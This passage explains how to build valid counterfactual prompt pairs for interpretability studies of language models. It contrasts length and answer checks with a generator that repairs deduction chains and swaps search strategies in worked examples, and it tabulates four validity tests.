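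Most of this relates to matching, and only loosely. Swapping the nouns in "The chef praises the waiters" without correcting the verb gives the ungrammatical "The waiters praises the chef". The new sentence has the same length and reverses who praises whom, so it would pass checks on length and on the answer. "The soup tasted the chef" would also pass them, and it is grammatical but far from typical.

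The generator can also be designed to produce only valid counterfactuals. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies how language models write out chains of deduction. Each prompt lists facts and rules, using single letters for statements, and includes worked examples. At each step, the model chooses known statements and a rule that applies to them. The clean and counterfactual prompts have the same structure and differ only in the details that should change one particular choice.

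One edit replaces a fact that the chain uses. The chain also contains a running list of what is known so far, so the program makes the same replacement there. If A becomes M among the facts, the list {A, K} becomes {M, K}. Without this repair, the list would contain a statement that nothing in the prompt supports, and no valid deduction could reach that state. A longer chain might also contain conclusions that depend on A, which would need repair too.

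Another edit keeps the facts the same and changes the search strategy in the worked examples. The clean examples explore all the nearest conclusions first, while the counterfactual examples follow one line of reasoning to its end. In one problem, the first strategy selects A next and the second selects F. The program requires each new chain to be as long as the one it replaces, so that positions still line up.

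The two edits test different influences on the model's choice of which statement to use next. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the attention heads identified with the first edit as reading facts and selecting statements, and those identified with the second as reading and carrying out the strategy. Using only one edit would give a partial account of how the model makes the choice.

The table compares the two approaches on the four tests of validity.

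| Test | CircuitKIT's checks | Nguyen and colleagues' generator |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | not directly | yes, because it fills a fixed format |
| Reachable | not directly | partly, through repairs to the list of known statements |
| Typical | no | no |
| Matched | partly, through length, answer and shift in meaning | yes for structure and the intended change |

Neither approach measures how typical the edited prompt is. Researchers studying a next-token language model could add a simple filter that compares the probability the model gives to the whole clean prompt with the probability it gives to the edited one, and discards pairs with a large difference. This would catch implausible prompts such as "the soup that tasted the chef". It would also discard valid pairs just because one prompt contains a rare word, so researchers would need to check that the filter had not changed the mix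 of examples.
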